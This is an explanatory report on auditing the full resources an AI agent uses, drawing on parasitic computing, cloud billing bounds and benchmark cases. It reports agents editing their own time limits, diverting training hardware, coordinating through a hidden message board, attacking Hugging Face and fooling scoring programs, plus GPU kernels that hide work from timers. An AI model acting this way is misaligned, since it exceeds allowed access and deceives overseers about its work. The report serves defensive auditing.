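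In 2001, Albert-László Barabási, Vincent Freeh and two colleagues at the University of Notre Dame used web servers in North America, Europe and Asia to test candidate solutions to a logic problem. They did this without the owners' knowledge, by sending the servers ordinary messages rather than breaking into them. They called the method parasitic computing. Freeh describes it in *Computing with the TCP checksum* as one computer "extracting computation from another computer".

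The method relies on a check for damaged messages. A computer that sends a message over the internet splits it into blocks of 16 binary digits, adds the blocks together and includes a checksum, which is a number based on the sum. The receiving computer repeats the addition and discards the message without replying if the result doesn't match the checksum.

The Notre Dame researchers set the checksum to match the sum that a correct solution would have, then sent each candidate as a message. The servers discarded wrong candidates as damaged. A correct one passed the check and reached the web server's software. The software couldn't interpret it as a page request, so it sent back an error, which the researchers used to identify the solution.

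Suppose a solution must make exactly one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ true, and both *x*₃ and *x*₄ true. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the first condition holds when *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1 and the second when *x*₃ + *x*₄ = 2. The sender puts *x*₁ and *x*₃ in one block and *x*₂ and *x*₄ in another, with a zero before each digit to leave room for carrying. Adding the blocks tests both conditions at once, because the total is 01 10 in binary exactly when both hold. The researchers' test problem had 16 variables, which gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, candidate solutions.

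The researchers reported that the method used more computation than it saved. Each server contributed a few additions and a comparison, while sending and receiving a message took hundreds of processor cycles. If a message takes 500 cycles and checking a candidate directly takes 20, the sender uses 33 million cycles to avoid 1.3 million. The method also missed some correct solutions, because a lost message looks the same as a wrong candidate. Depending on the server, the share missed ranged from one in 100 to less than one in 17,000. The researchers thought that a version using more demanding services, such as encryption, might be efficient, but they hadn't built one.

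Each message takes more computation to send than it sets off, so a cap on the agent's own computation is still a tight limit here, and an accountant can ignore the servers' additions. The cap is not a tight limit when a free service does a lot of work for a short request. If a public mapping site uses two seconds of processor time to plan a route, an agent that asks for 9,000 routes has used five hours of the site's processor time.

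The owner of such a service can limit how many requests it accepts. Server owners couldn't limit parasitic computing this way, because a server that stopped checking messages couldn't communicate at all. The agent's principal can set a limit more easily, because its gateway can count outgoing messages.

### Jobs that outlive the run

The delivery agent's traffic simulation ran for ten hours after the agent stopped, but it was a single job on a billed server. Other jobs have no natural end or run on machines that the principal doesn't pay for.

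An agent can use a single command to create a scheduled task, which is a program that the operating system starts at set times until somebody removes it. Automatic build systems similarly compile and test a program whenever somebody proposes a change to its code. If each build occupies ten machines for 20 minutes, an agent that proposes 30 changes sets off 100 machine-hours of work, which the owner of the code pays for. During the July 2026 incident that the Hugging Face section below describes, OpenAI found that its agents had triggered another company's automatic workflow by proposing a change to that company's code.

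An agent can also post a request and leave others to answer it later. In May 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs couldn't reach a file it needed. It left a note on an internal server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day. A note like this doesn't limit how many agents look for the file, and they may still be looking after the first agent has stopped.

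The principal could charge for these jobs when the agent sets them up, when the work happens, or when somebody uses the result. Waiting for somebody to use the result would leave abandoned work uncharged. Charging as the work happens gives the most accurate figure, but the run may be over by then, which is too late to refuse anything. When the agent sets up a job, the gateway should therefore reserve the most that the job could use, then settle the reservation as the work happens, as Khan's scheme does for a model call.

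| Job | What to reserve at the start | When to release the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | time per repetition × number of repetitions | after somebody has removed the task |
| Automatic build | longest permitted build × number of machines | when the build ends |
| Open request | most work permitted per reply × number of replies | when the request expires and nobody is still working on it |

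The gateway can't set a maximum amount to reserve for a scheduled task that has no end date, so it should refuse the task until the agent supplies one. Open requests are the hardest to limit, because the people and agents who answer them may ignore any limit in the note. A principal who can't enforce a limit has to forbid open requests or accept that the amount reserved is a guess.

Researchers comparing agents have an easier option, which is to shut down everything when a run stops and ignore any result that arrives later.

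### The AI Scientist and ROME

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI presented in 2024, is an early case of an agent extending its own resources. It wrote code, ran experiments and drafted research papers. Sakana AI reported that in one run the system changed its experiment code so that the program relaunched itself, and processes multiplied until somebody intervened. When other experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

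None of this needed an outside machine. The limit was in a file that the agent could change, so the agent could get around it. A resource container like the ones Banga and colleagues built would have charged every relaunched process to the same account, provided the agent couldn't alter the container.

*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on its ROME agent, describes a training system in which one program trains the model, another runs the isolated environments where the agent acts, and a third manages what the model sees. Alibaba reported that the agent diverted some of the hardware to other uses during training.

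The diverted hardware belonged to the training run, so even the hardware rule covers it. But it was not a commanded resource, because those work towards the agent's task and the diverted hardware did not. A record of only what the task needed would leave it out. To limit what an agent can bring about, a principal has to charge for everything the agent sets in motion, including work that doesn't help with the task.

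### Separate budgets in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model for internal use. Each agent's task in the test was to break into a program through one particular weakness. OpenAI ran the test at least tens of thousands of times, with varying budgets, and meant to keep the runs isolated from one another.

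METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another through an internal server for installing software and turned it into a message board. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set and were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them.

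The agents used one another's budgets in several ways. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 runs at random, and nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

The newcomer appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to try risky experiments that could help the others but ruin their own chances. Some of these agents left scripts that sent information about the scoring program to the board after the agent had submitted its answer. One script sent the beginning of the command that started the scoring program, which no agent could have observed during its own run.

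OpenAI reports that the agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the computers that process its datasets. A script on these workers kept checking for new instructions. Under the control rule, the workers count as the agents' resources for as long as the agents could direct them, even though neither OpenAI nor the agents were paying for them.

These accounts suggest that the computation behind a result may exceed the budget of the agent that produces it. Suppose agent A has 2 million tokens, uses 1.9 million on a problem and posts its notes. Agent B has 10 million and uses 50,000 to read the notes. Both stay within their budgets, and neither started the other, so the conservation rule holds in each tree. But B's result depends on A's 1.9 million tokens as well as its own. If 1,200 agents with 2 million tokens each pool their work, up to 2.4 billion tokens can go into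 one result.

Pooling also leads agents to use more of their budgets. An agent working alone with 20,000 tokens left and no prospect of success has little use for them, so the average run may use much less than its limit. When others can use those tokens, total use moves closer to the sum of all the limits, even though no agent exceeds its own.

A principal who wants to limit what the agents can bring about therefore needs a budget for the group as well as for each run. The group should include every agent that can write somewhere another agent can read, even if the principal has told them not to communicate. OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated, so grouping them by permitted communication would have put each agent in its own group.

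METR couldn't determine how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction. It judges that they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even by running for a very long time. But they never found a general way to fool the scoring in the period METR studied, and much of their effort went into evading a check that OpenAI had not switched on. METR relied on AI models to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it warns that the models' summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

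### When a physical process counts as computation

An agent can also get an answer from a process that doesn't run on a computer. Suppose the delivery firm wants to know how much a new roof design would change the air resistance of its vans, and the agent books a laboratory with a wind tunnel and a quarter-scale model.

Air flows around the model in the same pattern as around the van if speed multiplied by length is the same for both. A van travelling at 20 metres per second therefore corresponds to a quarter-scale model in a wind of 80 metres per second. The force of the air is proportional to the frontal area times the square of the speed. The model has a sixteenth of the area, and the square of the wind speed is 16 times as large, so the force on the model equals the force on the van. The laboratory can read this force off a scale, whereas a computer simulation might take many hours to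 calculate it.

The air in the tunnel replaces a computation, though most people wouldn't call it a computer. Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, offer one way to decide whether it counts as one. As *An Atemporal Model of Physical Complexity* (2018) summarises their requirement, a person computing with a physical system must be able to represent its relevant workings abstractly and have a "sufficiently correct theory" of how it behaves. The 2018 paper's example is colliding billiard balls. Newton's mechanics describes them well enough for somebody to encode a question in their starting positions and read the answer from where they end up.

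By this standard, the wind tunnel computes when engineers trust the scaling rule and use the tunnel to find a number. They encode the question in the shape of the model and the speed of the wind, let the air flow, and convert the measured force into an answer about the van. If they run the same test to check whether the scaling rule is correct, they are doing an experiment. The standard also excludes processes that nobody uses to represent anything, such as rain falling on the depot.

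This account of computing is sensible, but it is awkward as a rule for a budget. A meter can't record what somebody intended or understood, and a laboratory might use one session for both purposes. The agent may also know nothing about the scaling rule, in which case the laboratory's staff are computing with the tunnel and the agent is not.

The firm can avoid the question by charging for the session in hours or dollars, whatever its purpose. Converting the session into arithmetical operations would be no more reliable than it was for the human brain. A simulation divides the air into cells, and the number of operations depends on their size. Halving the cells' width gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the same hour in the tunnel would count as 16 times as much computation.

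### The environment as memory

Horsman and her colleagues' requirement also leaves out surroundings that help an agent that has no theory of them. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies such help in reinforcement learning. Its everyday example is a reader who folds the corner of a page instead of remembering the page number.

They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. If *o* is the artifact and *o*′ is the earlier observation, then for some earlier time *t*′

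*P*(*O*ₜ′ = *o*′ | *O*ₜ = *o*) = 1

The folded corner is an artifact because the reader must have seen the page unfolded before. Martin and colleagues prove that if an agent's history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from that history without losing any information about what the agent will observe next. The artifact already provides the information that the removed observation would have added.

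To measure the effect, researchers trained agents to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. The agents could see only the area around them, and the cells differed only in faint random patterns. In some tests, the researchers drew the shortest route on the floor. The simplest agents chose among four moves, using between 16 and 576 learned numbers, or weights, for each move. An agent with 16 weights per move and a visible route collected more reward than one with 64 weights per move and no route. On this comparison, the route replaced at most 48 weights per move.

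That comparison somewhat overstates the path's benefit, because without the path none of these agents could reach the goal with fewer than 256 weights. Agents with fewer weights also saw a smaller part of the image, so the number of weights reflects how much an agent could see as well as how much it could remember. But the effect also appeared in other tests, including some with neural networks and some where the path was random or replaced by landmarks.

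In the version closest to an ordinary agent's situation, the agent left a fading trail wherever it went. The reward didn't encourage it to leave or follow the trail. At 256 weights per move, the trail let it match or beat a larger agent without one. The evidence at 400 weights was weaker, and the researchers didn't get the neural networks to learn in this changing environment.

The trail and the drawn route should be counted separately. The agent makes the trail by moving, and those moves are already counted in its resource use. The drawn route, which is the shortest one, is work the researchers did earlier, like the delivery firm's table. If nobody clears the environment between runs, either can help a later run without being counted in that run's resource use.

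The message board at OpenAI worked as this kind of memory. METR found that when an agent's computer reset, the agent's memory returned to an earlier state but its messages on the board remained, so agents began saving copies of their notes there. OpenAI had already removed an earlier board by replacing the server on 6 July, and agents set up new ones two days later. OpenAI notes that its model had been trained while a board existed, so the habit may have survived in the model's weights.

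On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. A meter that started at zero for each run would have counted their reading and use of this material, but not the work of producing it. Clearing an agent's own notes between runs therefore doesn't keep earlier work out of later runs if the agent can leave material elsewhere.

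### The delivery agent's nightly job

Suppose the delivery agent leaves a scheduled task on one of the company's servers, which updates the traffic forecasts for 15 minutes every night over the next 30 nights. The entry for the surroundings is

30 × 0.25 hours = 7.5 machine-hours

The agent's own meter records none of this, because the first repetition starts after the agent has stopped. The meter reads 0.8 machine-hours, and the job is more than nine times that. If the gateway had required a reservation when the agent created the task, it would have rejected the task, because the agent had 12 minutes left, which isn't enough for even the first night.

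Without an end date, the task would use about 91 machine-hours in a year. If the firm finds and removes the task after ten nights, the charge is 2.5 machine-hours, and the remaining five go back to the budget. As with the agent's saved notes, later runs should be charged only for reading the forecasts.

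## Checking that the count is complete

The delivery firm can charge the agent for the nightly job only if somebody finds out that the job exists. Neither the agent's own meter nor a balanced ledger will reveal it. The firm can look for missing entries in five steps:

1. List every route by which the agent can get work done.
2. Send each route through a gateway or close it.
3. Compare the agent's ledger with invoices and providers' logs.
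4. After the run, look for jobs, accounts and stored files that remain.
5. Repeat the run with one route closed and see how far the result falls.

### Listing the routes

The list should start from what the agent can reach, which may be much more than the tools the firm meant it to use. It should include every network address that answers the agent, every password it can read, every file it can write and every person it can message. For the delivery agent, it might look like this:

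| Route | What the agent got through it | Where the firm can record or refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | five subagents | the operating system of every server |
| Outside services | 40 calls to a larger model | a gateway that holds the passwords |
| Messages to people | three dispatchers and a depot manager | the firm's mail system |
| Stored files | the distance table | the file server's access log |
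| Jobs set to run later | the nightly forecasts | the program that schedules tasks |

Making the list can reveal an unmetered route before the agent uses it, but the list will omit any route that nobody recognises as one. For example, few people would have listed OpenAI's server for installing software as a way for agents to communicate.

Researchers have had to keep similar lists when they test AI-written programs for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. In these tests, an agent rewrites a short GPU program, called a kernel, and scores higher the faster the new version runs, so it can raise its score by hiding work from the timer.

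*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a set of 235 such problems, lists the tricks that agents have tried and a defence against each. Some agents hid work in extra threads, so the test software counts threads. Others replaced the timing functions, so the software checks those functions' memory addresses before and after each test. Such a list covers only known tricks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, which describes an update to an older set of 250 GPU tasks, warns that new tricks appear after each repair and are often harder to detect. It recommends inspecting any program with a high score, even if it passes every automatic check.

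### Watching a route or closing it

A gateway records how much the agent sends, where it goes and what comes back. It misses anything that bypasses it and any work that an outside service passes on to others. Before a run, the firm can have a test program try every forbidden route and confirm that each attempt fails and leaves a record. This would expose a badly configured gateway, but the agent may still find a route the test missed.

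Closing a route is more reliable, but it also prevents legitimate use. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once. *SOL-ExecBench* bans extra streams because agents hid work on them. The ban may prevent an honest program from matching the speed of the program it has to beat, but the benchmark's designers accept this because heavy language-model kernels typically gain little from extra streams. Similarly, if the delivery firm blocked its agent's email, the agent couldn't recruit dispatchers, but it also couldn't ask whether a loading bay was open.

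### Comparing the ledger with other people's records

The ledger lists 40 calls to the outside model at $0.50 each, or $20. If the provider's invoice says $26, either 12 calls bypassed the gateway or the ledger has the wrong price. The firm should match individual calls as well as totals, because errors can cancel out. If the gateway missed 12 of this agent's calls but charged this agent for 12 of another agent's, the totals would still agree.

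Invoices are good evidence because the agent doesn't write them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify the technical part of a cloud company's billing records, such as which machines they rented and for how long. But cloud companies usually can't inspect their customers' code or data, so an invoice may show ten hours on a server without showing whether any of that time was spent on delivery routes.

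The comparison also misses work that nobody bills to the firm, such as work by subagents on its idle servers, advice from the depot manager or answers from a free chatbot. The firm can check its own servers' logs for the subagents, but if the agent uses a stranger's account, the invoice goes to the stranger.

### What a cloud company can measure

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies help governments check what AI developers report about training their models. A cloud company may not know which jobs a customer ran, but it knows how much computing the customer used in total. No single job on its machines can have used more than that, so the total is an upper bound for each job. The simplest version uses only billing data:

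operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform up to about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision often used for AI. A customer who rents one for ten hours can therefore perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 36,000 = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Chips rarely run at their peak, so Heim and colleagues also multiply by an assumed average utilisation. The result is a more realistic estimate but not an upper bound, because a customer may use the chips more efficiently than average. Cloud companies can measure use more directly from chip counters, memory traffic or power consumption.

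Heim and colleagues focused mainly on very large training runs, but the same reasoning applies to an agent. A bound below the agent's limit confirms that the agent stayed within the limit on that company's machines, but if the bound is above the limit, the agent may or may not have exceeded it. For example, an H100 could process up to 1.8 billion tokens in ten hours with a model of 10 billion active parameters, so the bound can't show that a run stayed below 2 million tokens. The firm can get a tighter bound by opening a separate cloud account for each run, so that the customer's total includes no other work.

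The main weakness is that a customer can divide work among several companies. Suppose an agent has a limit of 100 machine-hours and uses 80 at each of five companies. Each company reports a total below the limit, but the agent has used 400 machine-hours. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in banking, which means splitting a large transaction into small ones to avoid a report to the regulator.

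They expect structuring to be difficult for the largest training runs. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so if the reporting threshold is just above what current models need, a developer would have to spread the work over more than ten companies, and few companies have enough chips. This argument doesn't apply to an agent's budget, because it is much easier to find five companies that will each rent out 80 machine-hours.

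Heim and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies should share information in ways that protect customers' privacy, and should estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. The rate would help if a developer trained a model for one month at each of three companies. No company would see a total above the threshold, but each would see computation fast enough to cross it if the job continued there. Another problem is that a developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself.

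One proposal was for the United States to extend Executive Order 14110, which introduced reporting requirements for large AI training runs and computing clusters in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a US scheme of this kind would need a different starting point.

### Looking for what remains

Before a run, the firm can list every scheduled task, running program, account and file the agent can reach, then make the same list after the agent stops and compare the two. For the delivery agent, the second list would include a new scheduled task. If the firm removes this task the next morning, after one repetition, the task will have used 15 minutes instead of 7.5 hours. The run's total would be 1.05 machine-hours, still slightly over the limit.

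The firm needs to close any new accounts with outside services, because this agent or another agent could use them later. New files may contain work that a later run could reuse without it being counted, so the firm has to decide whether to delete the files or record them.

This check misses programs that finish and delete themselves before the second list, jobs on other people's machines, and people who are still working on the agent's requests. The firm should also repeat the inspection a few days later, because agents can rebuild what the firm removes, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board.

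### Closing one route and running again

Rerunning the agent without one of its routes shows how much the result depends on that route. For instance, the small model that Su and colleagues started from did far worse on Humanity's Last Exam when it couldn't call other models.

The test can also reveal unrecorded help if the firm closes a route that the agent never used, according to the ledger. If the ledger shows no internet use but the agent's plans get worse without the internet, the ledger is probably missing something. Alternatively, closing the connection may have also broken something the agent legitimately needed.

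One rerun is rarely enough, because an agent's results vary. Suppose the total distance in the plan has a standard deviation of 20 kilometres between identical runs. A 20-kilometre difference between two plans could then easily be chance. With ten runs with everything open and ten with one route closed, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 20 × √(2/10), or about 9 kilometres, so a difference of 20 kilometres is unlikely to be chance. Testing all five of the delivery agent's routes this way would take 60 runs, ten with everything open and ten with each route closed.

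The test misses resources that can replace each other, such as two subagents that plan the same routes. An agent that loses access to the outside model may ask the dispatchers for more help instead, so the firm should compare the ledgers of the two runs as well as the results.

Comparing results on different tasks can be an easier way to do this check. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the score of one of the company's models on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, rose 20% over a weekend to about 64%. Its scores on other tests didn't rise similarly, which made the staff suspicious, and they found a loophole.

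### Did the result need more work than the meter recorded?

The firm can also check the count against the result. If producing the result takes a known minimum of work and the meter recorded less, some of the work is missing from the count. For example, an agent that returned the factors of RSA-250 after 0.8 machine-hours almost certainly didn't find them by itself, since the published calculation took 2,700 core-years. It may have used other people's machines or copied the published factors, but this test doesn't show which.

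GPU benchmarks allow a more exact version of this check, because a chip's maximum speed sets a minimum time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers, with 4,096 rows and columns each. This takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion per second, so it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the numbers to and from memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen during the calculation, so the minimum for the whole task is still 0.138 milliseconds, and a measured time of 0.05 milliseconds means something is wrong.

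*SOL-ExecBench* calculates a minimum like this for every problem. When a program appears to beat it, reviewers check both the program and the calculation. But a false reading can also be above the minimum. If a program takes 1 millisecond and hides 0.8 milliseconds from the timer, the timer shows 0.2 milliseconds, which is physically possible.

A reading below the minimum can also be accurate, because the minimum may assume a particular method. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write faster GPU programs. One task was to multiply a matrix by another that has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference program did a full multiplication, including the zeros. The model's version multiplied each row by a single number and ran 64 times as fast.

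If both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 137 billion operations and the shortcut takes 17 million. With two-byte numbers, an H100 could move the necessary data in about 0.02 milliseconds. A reviewer who used the 0.138-millisecond minimum would therefore wrongly suspect that some of the work had been hidden.

For most of an agent's tasks, nobody knows the minimum. Nobody has proved how many tokens it takes to plan routes for 40 vans, so this test would not reveal that the delivery agent's meter left out 3 million of them. The firm could instead investigate plans that are much better than earlier ones made with the same budget. Similarly, when a program appeared more than three times as fast as the reference, Li and colleagues ran it on a second GPU of the same type and accepted the result only if the two readings differed by less than 10%. This catches random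 errors, but a timer that leaves out some of the work will leave it out on both GPUs.

### A timer that watched one queue

This happened in an early version of CUDA-L1, named after CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. Li and colleagues used the 250 tasks in KernelBench and rewarded their model for speed. The test software recorded start and end times on the GPU's main stream, and the model learned to put work on other streams, where the timer missed it.

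If a program puts 10 milliseconds of work on a second stream and its main stream finishes in 0.5 milliseconds, the timer shows only 0.5. The program then appears 20 times as fast as a reference that takes 10 milliseconds, though both take the same time. The software waited for every stream to finish, but only after it had recorded the end time.

Of the model's 250 programs, 82 (32.8%) used this loophole, and the apparent overall speed-up was 18-fold. Li and colleagues concluded that better instructions to the model would not be enough. They changed the timer so that the main stream waits for all the others before recording the end time. With this and other safeguards, they report an average speed-up of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42. The average is much higher than the median because a few programs became much faster, one of them 120-fold.

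The delivery agent's own meter has the same flaw as the original timer, because it stops when the agent stops and doesn't count the subagents. The same correction applies, so the firm should close the ledger only when everything the agent started has finished.

Other GPU programs delayed the work until after the timer stopped, much like the nightly job. They returned a placeholder and computed the answer only when the test software checked it. Users on GitHub discovered this, and Li and colleagues now check that the output exists in memory before the timer stops.

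A third group saved answers from earlier repetitions. *SOL-ExecBench* describes a program that did the calculation once while the GPU recorded its commands for later replay. The recording contained no work, so every timed replay took almost no time, but the correct answer from the first pass was still in memory.

BlueDot describes a similar risk in one of METR's tests, where an agent has to speed up a script that trains a model. The agent could copy the finished weights instead of training them. The timer would correctly show a few seconds, but that time would not include the earlier training run that produced the weights.

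### Sakana AI's speed claims

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer shows how such errors can end up in a published result. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system wrote GPU programs up to 381 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

Outside researchers couldn't confirm the speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana AI's admission that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which in some cases let the system avoid the check for correct answers. The company apologised and said it was revising its paper and results.

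*Kevin* (2025) explains how a memory fault in KernelBench could have this effect. The test software ran the reference program first, then let the tested program reuse the memory that still held the reference program's answer. A program that calculated only part of the answer would pass, because the rest was already there. The timer accurately measured the tested program's work, but it didn't count the work the reference program had done to produce the rest of the answer.

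A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports tests of a newer system on KernelBench tasks. The system's average speed-up was 3.13 times on all 200 tasks, but only 1.49 times without the tasks that had exploitable flaws. Some programs showed false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

Some of KernelBench's flawed tasks needed far less work than they appeared to. In one type, the program had to convert a list of *n* numbers into shares that add up to 1, then average them. That average is always 1/*n*, so the program could return the right answer without reading the input. An unusually low meter reading can therefore mean that the task was easier than its designers thought.

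*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) accounts for these flaws when it compares its own system with Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000 programs. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest program that the archive listed as correct and checked whether it exploited the test or merely called PyTorch. If it did either, they rejected it and checked the next fastest.

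### The completed delivery ledger

The final version of the delivery run includes five subagents, 40 calls to an outside model, three paid dispatchers, half an hour of unpaid advice and the distance table. The nightly job replaces the rented traffic simulation. Each line of the table except the last adds something to the line above. The last line counts the distance table in full instead of only its share for one of 20 runs.

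| What the count includes | Tokens | Machine-hours | Purchases | People's time | Evidence for the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own meter | 1.2 million | 0.8 | $0 | 0 | the meter |
| Subagents and the nightly job | 4.2 million | 8.3 | $0 | 0 | server logs and the list of scheduled tasks |
| The outside model and the dispatchers | 4.92 million | 8.3 | $170 | 6 hours | invoices and the provider's token reports |
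| The depot manager's help | 4.92 million | 8.3 | $170 | 6.5 hours | sent messages and the manager's own estimate |
| The distance table, amortised | 4.92 million | 28.3 | $170 | 6.5 hours | records of the team that made it |
| The distance table, in full | 4.92 million | 408.3 | $170 | 6.5 hours | the same records |

The first line is within the budget of 2 million tokens and 1 machine-hour, and every other line exceeds both limits. The 8.3 machine-hours are a minimum, because the ledger recorded only the subagents' tokens and not the time they spent on the five idle servers. If each server was busy for half an hour, the firm would have to add 2.5 machine-hours. The outside model's machine time is also unknown, but the $20 charge and the token count cover that work in other units.

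To control costs, the firm needs to count the $170 in purchases plus the bill for the agent's own model and machine. It needs the amortised line only when deciding whether to make another distance table.

Researchers comparing this agent with another should use the third line, as long as both agents have the same distance table and can't get unpaid help. If the researchers shut everything down when the agent stops, the nightly job never runs, so they can leave out its 7.5 machine-hours.

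A principal who wants to limit what the agent can bring about should use the fourth line, which includes the depot manager's time. If the agent had a subagent build the distance table for this job, the last line applies instead.
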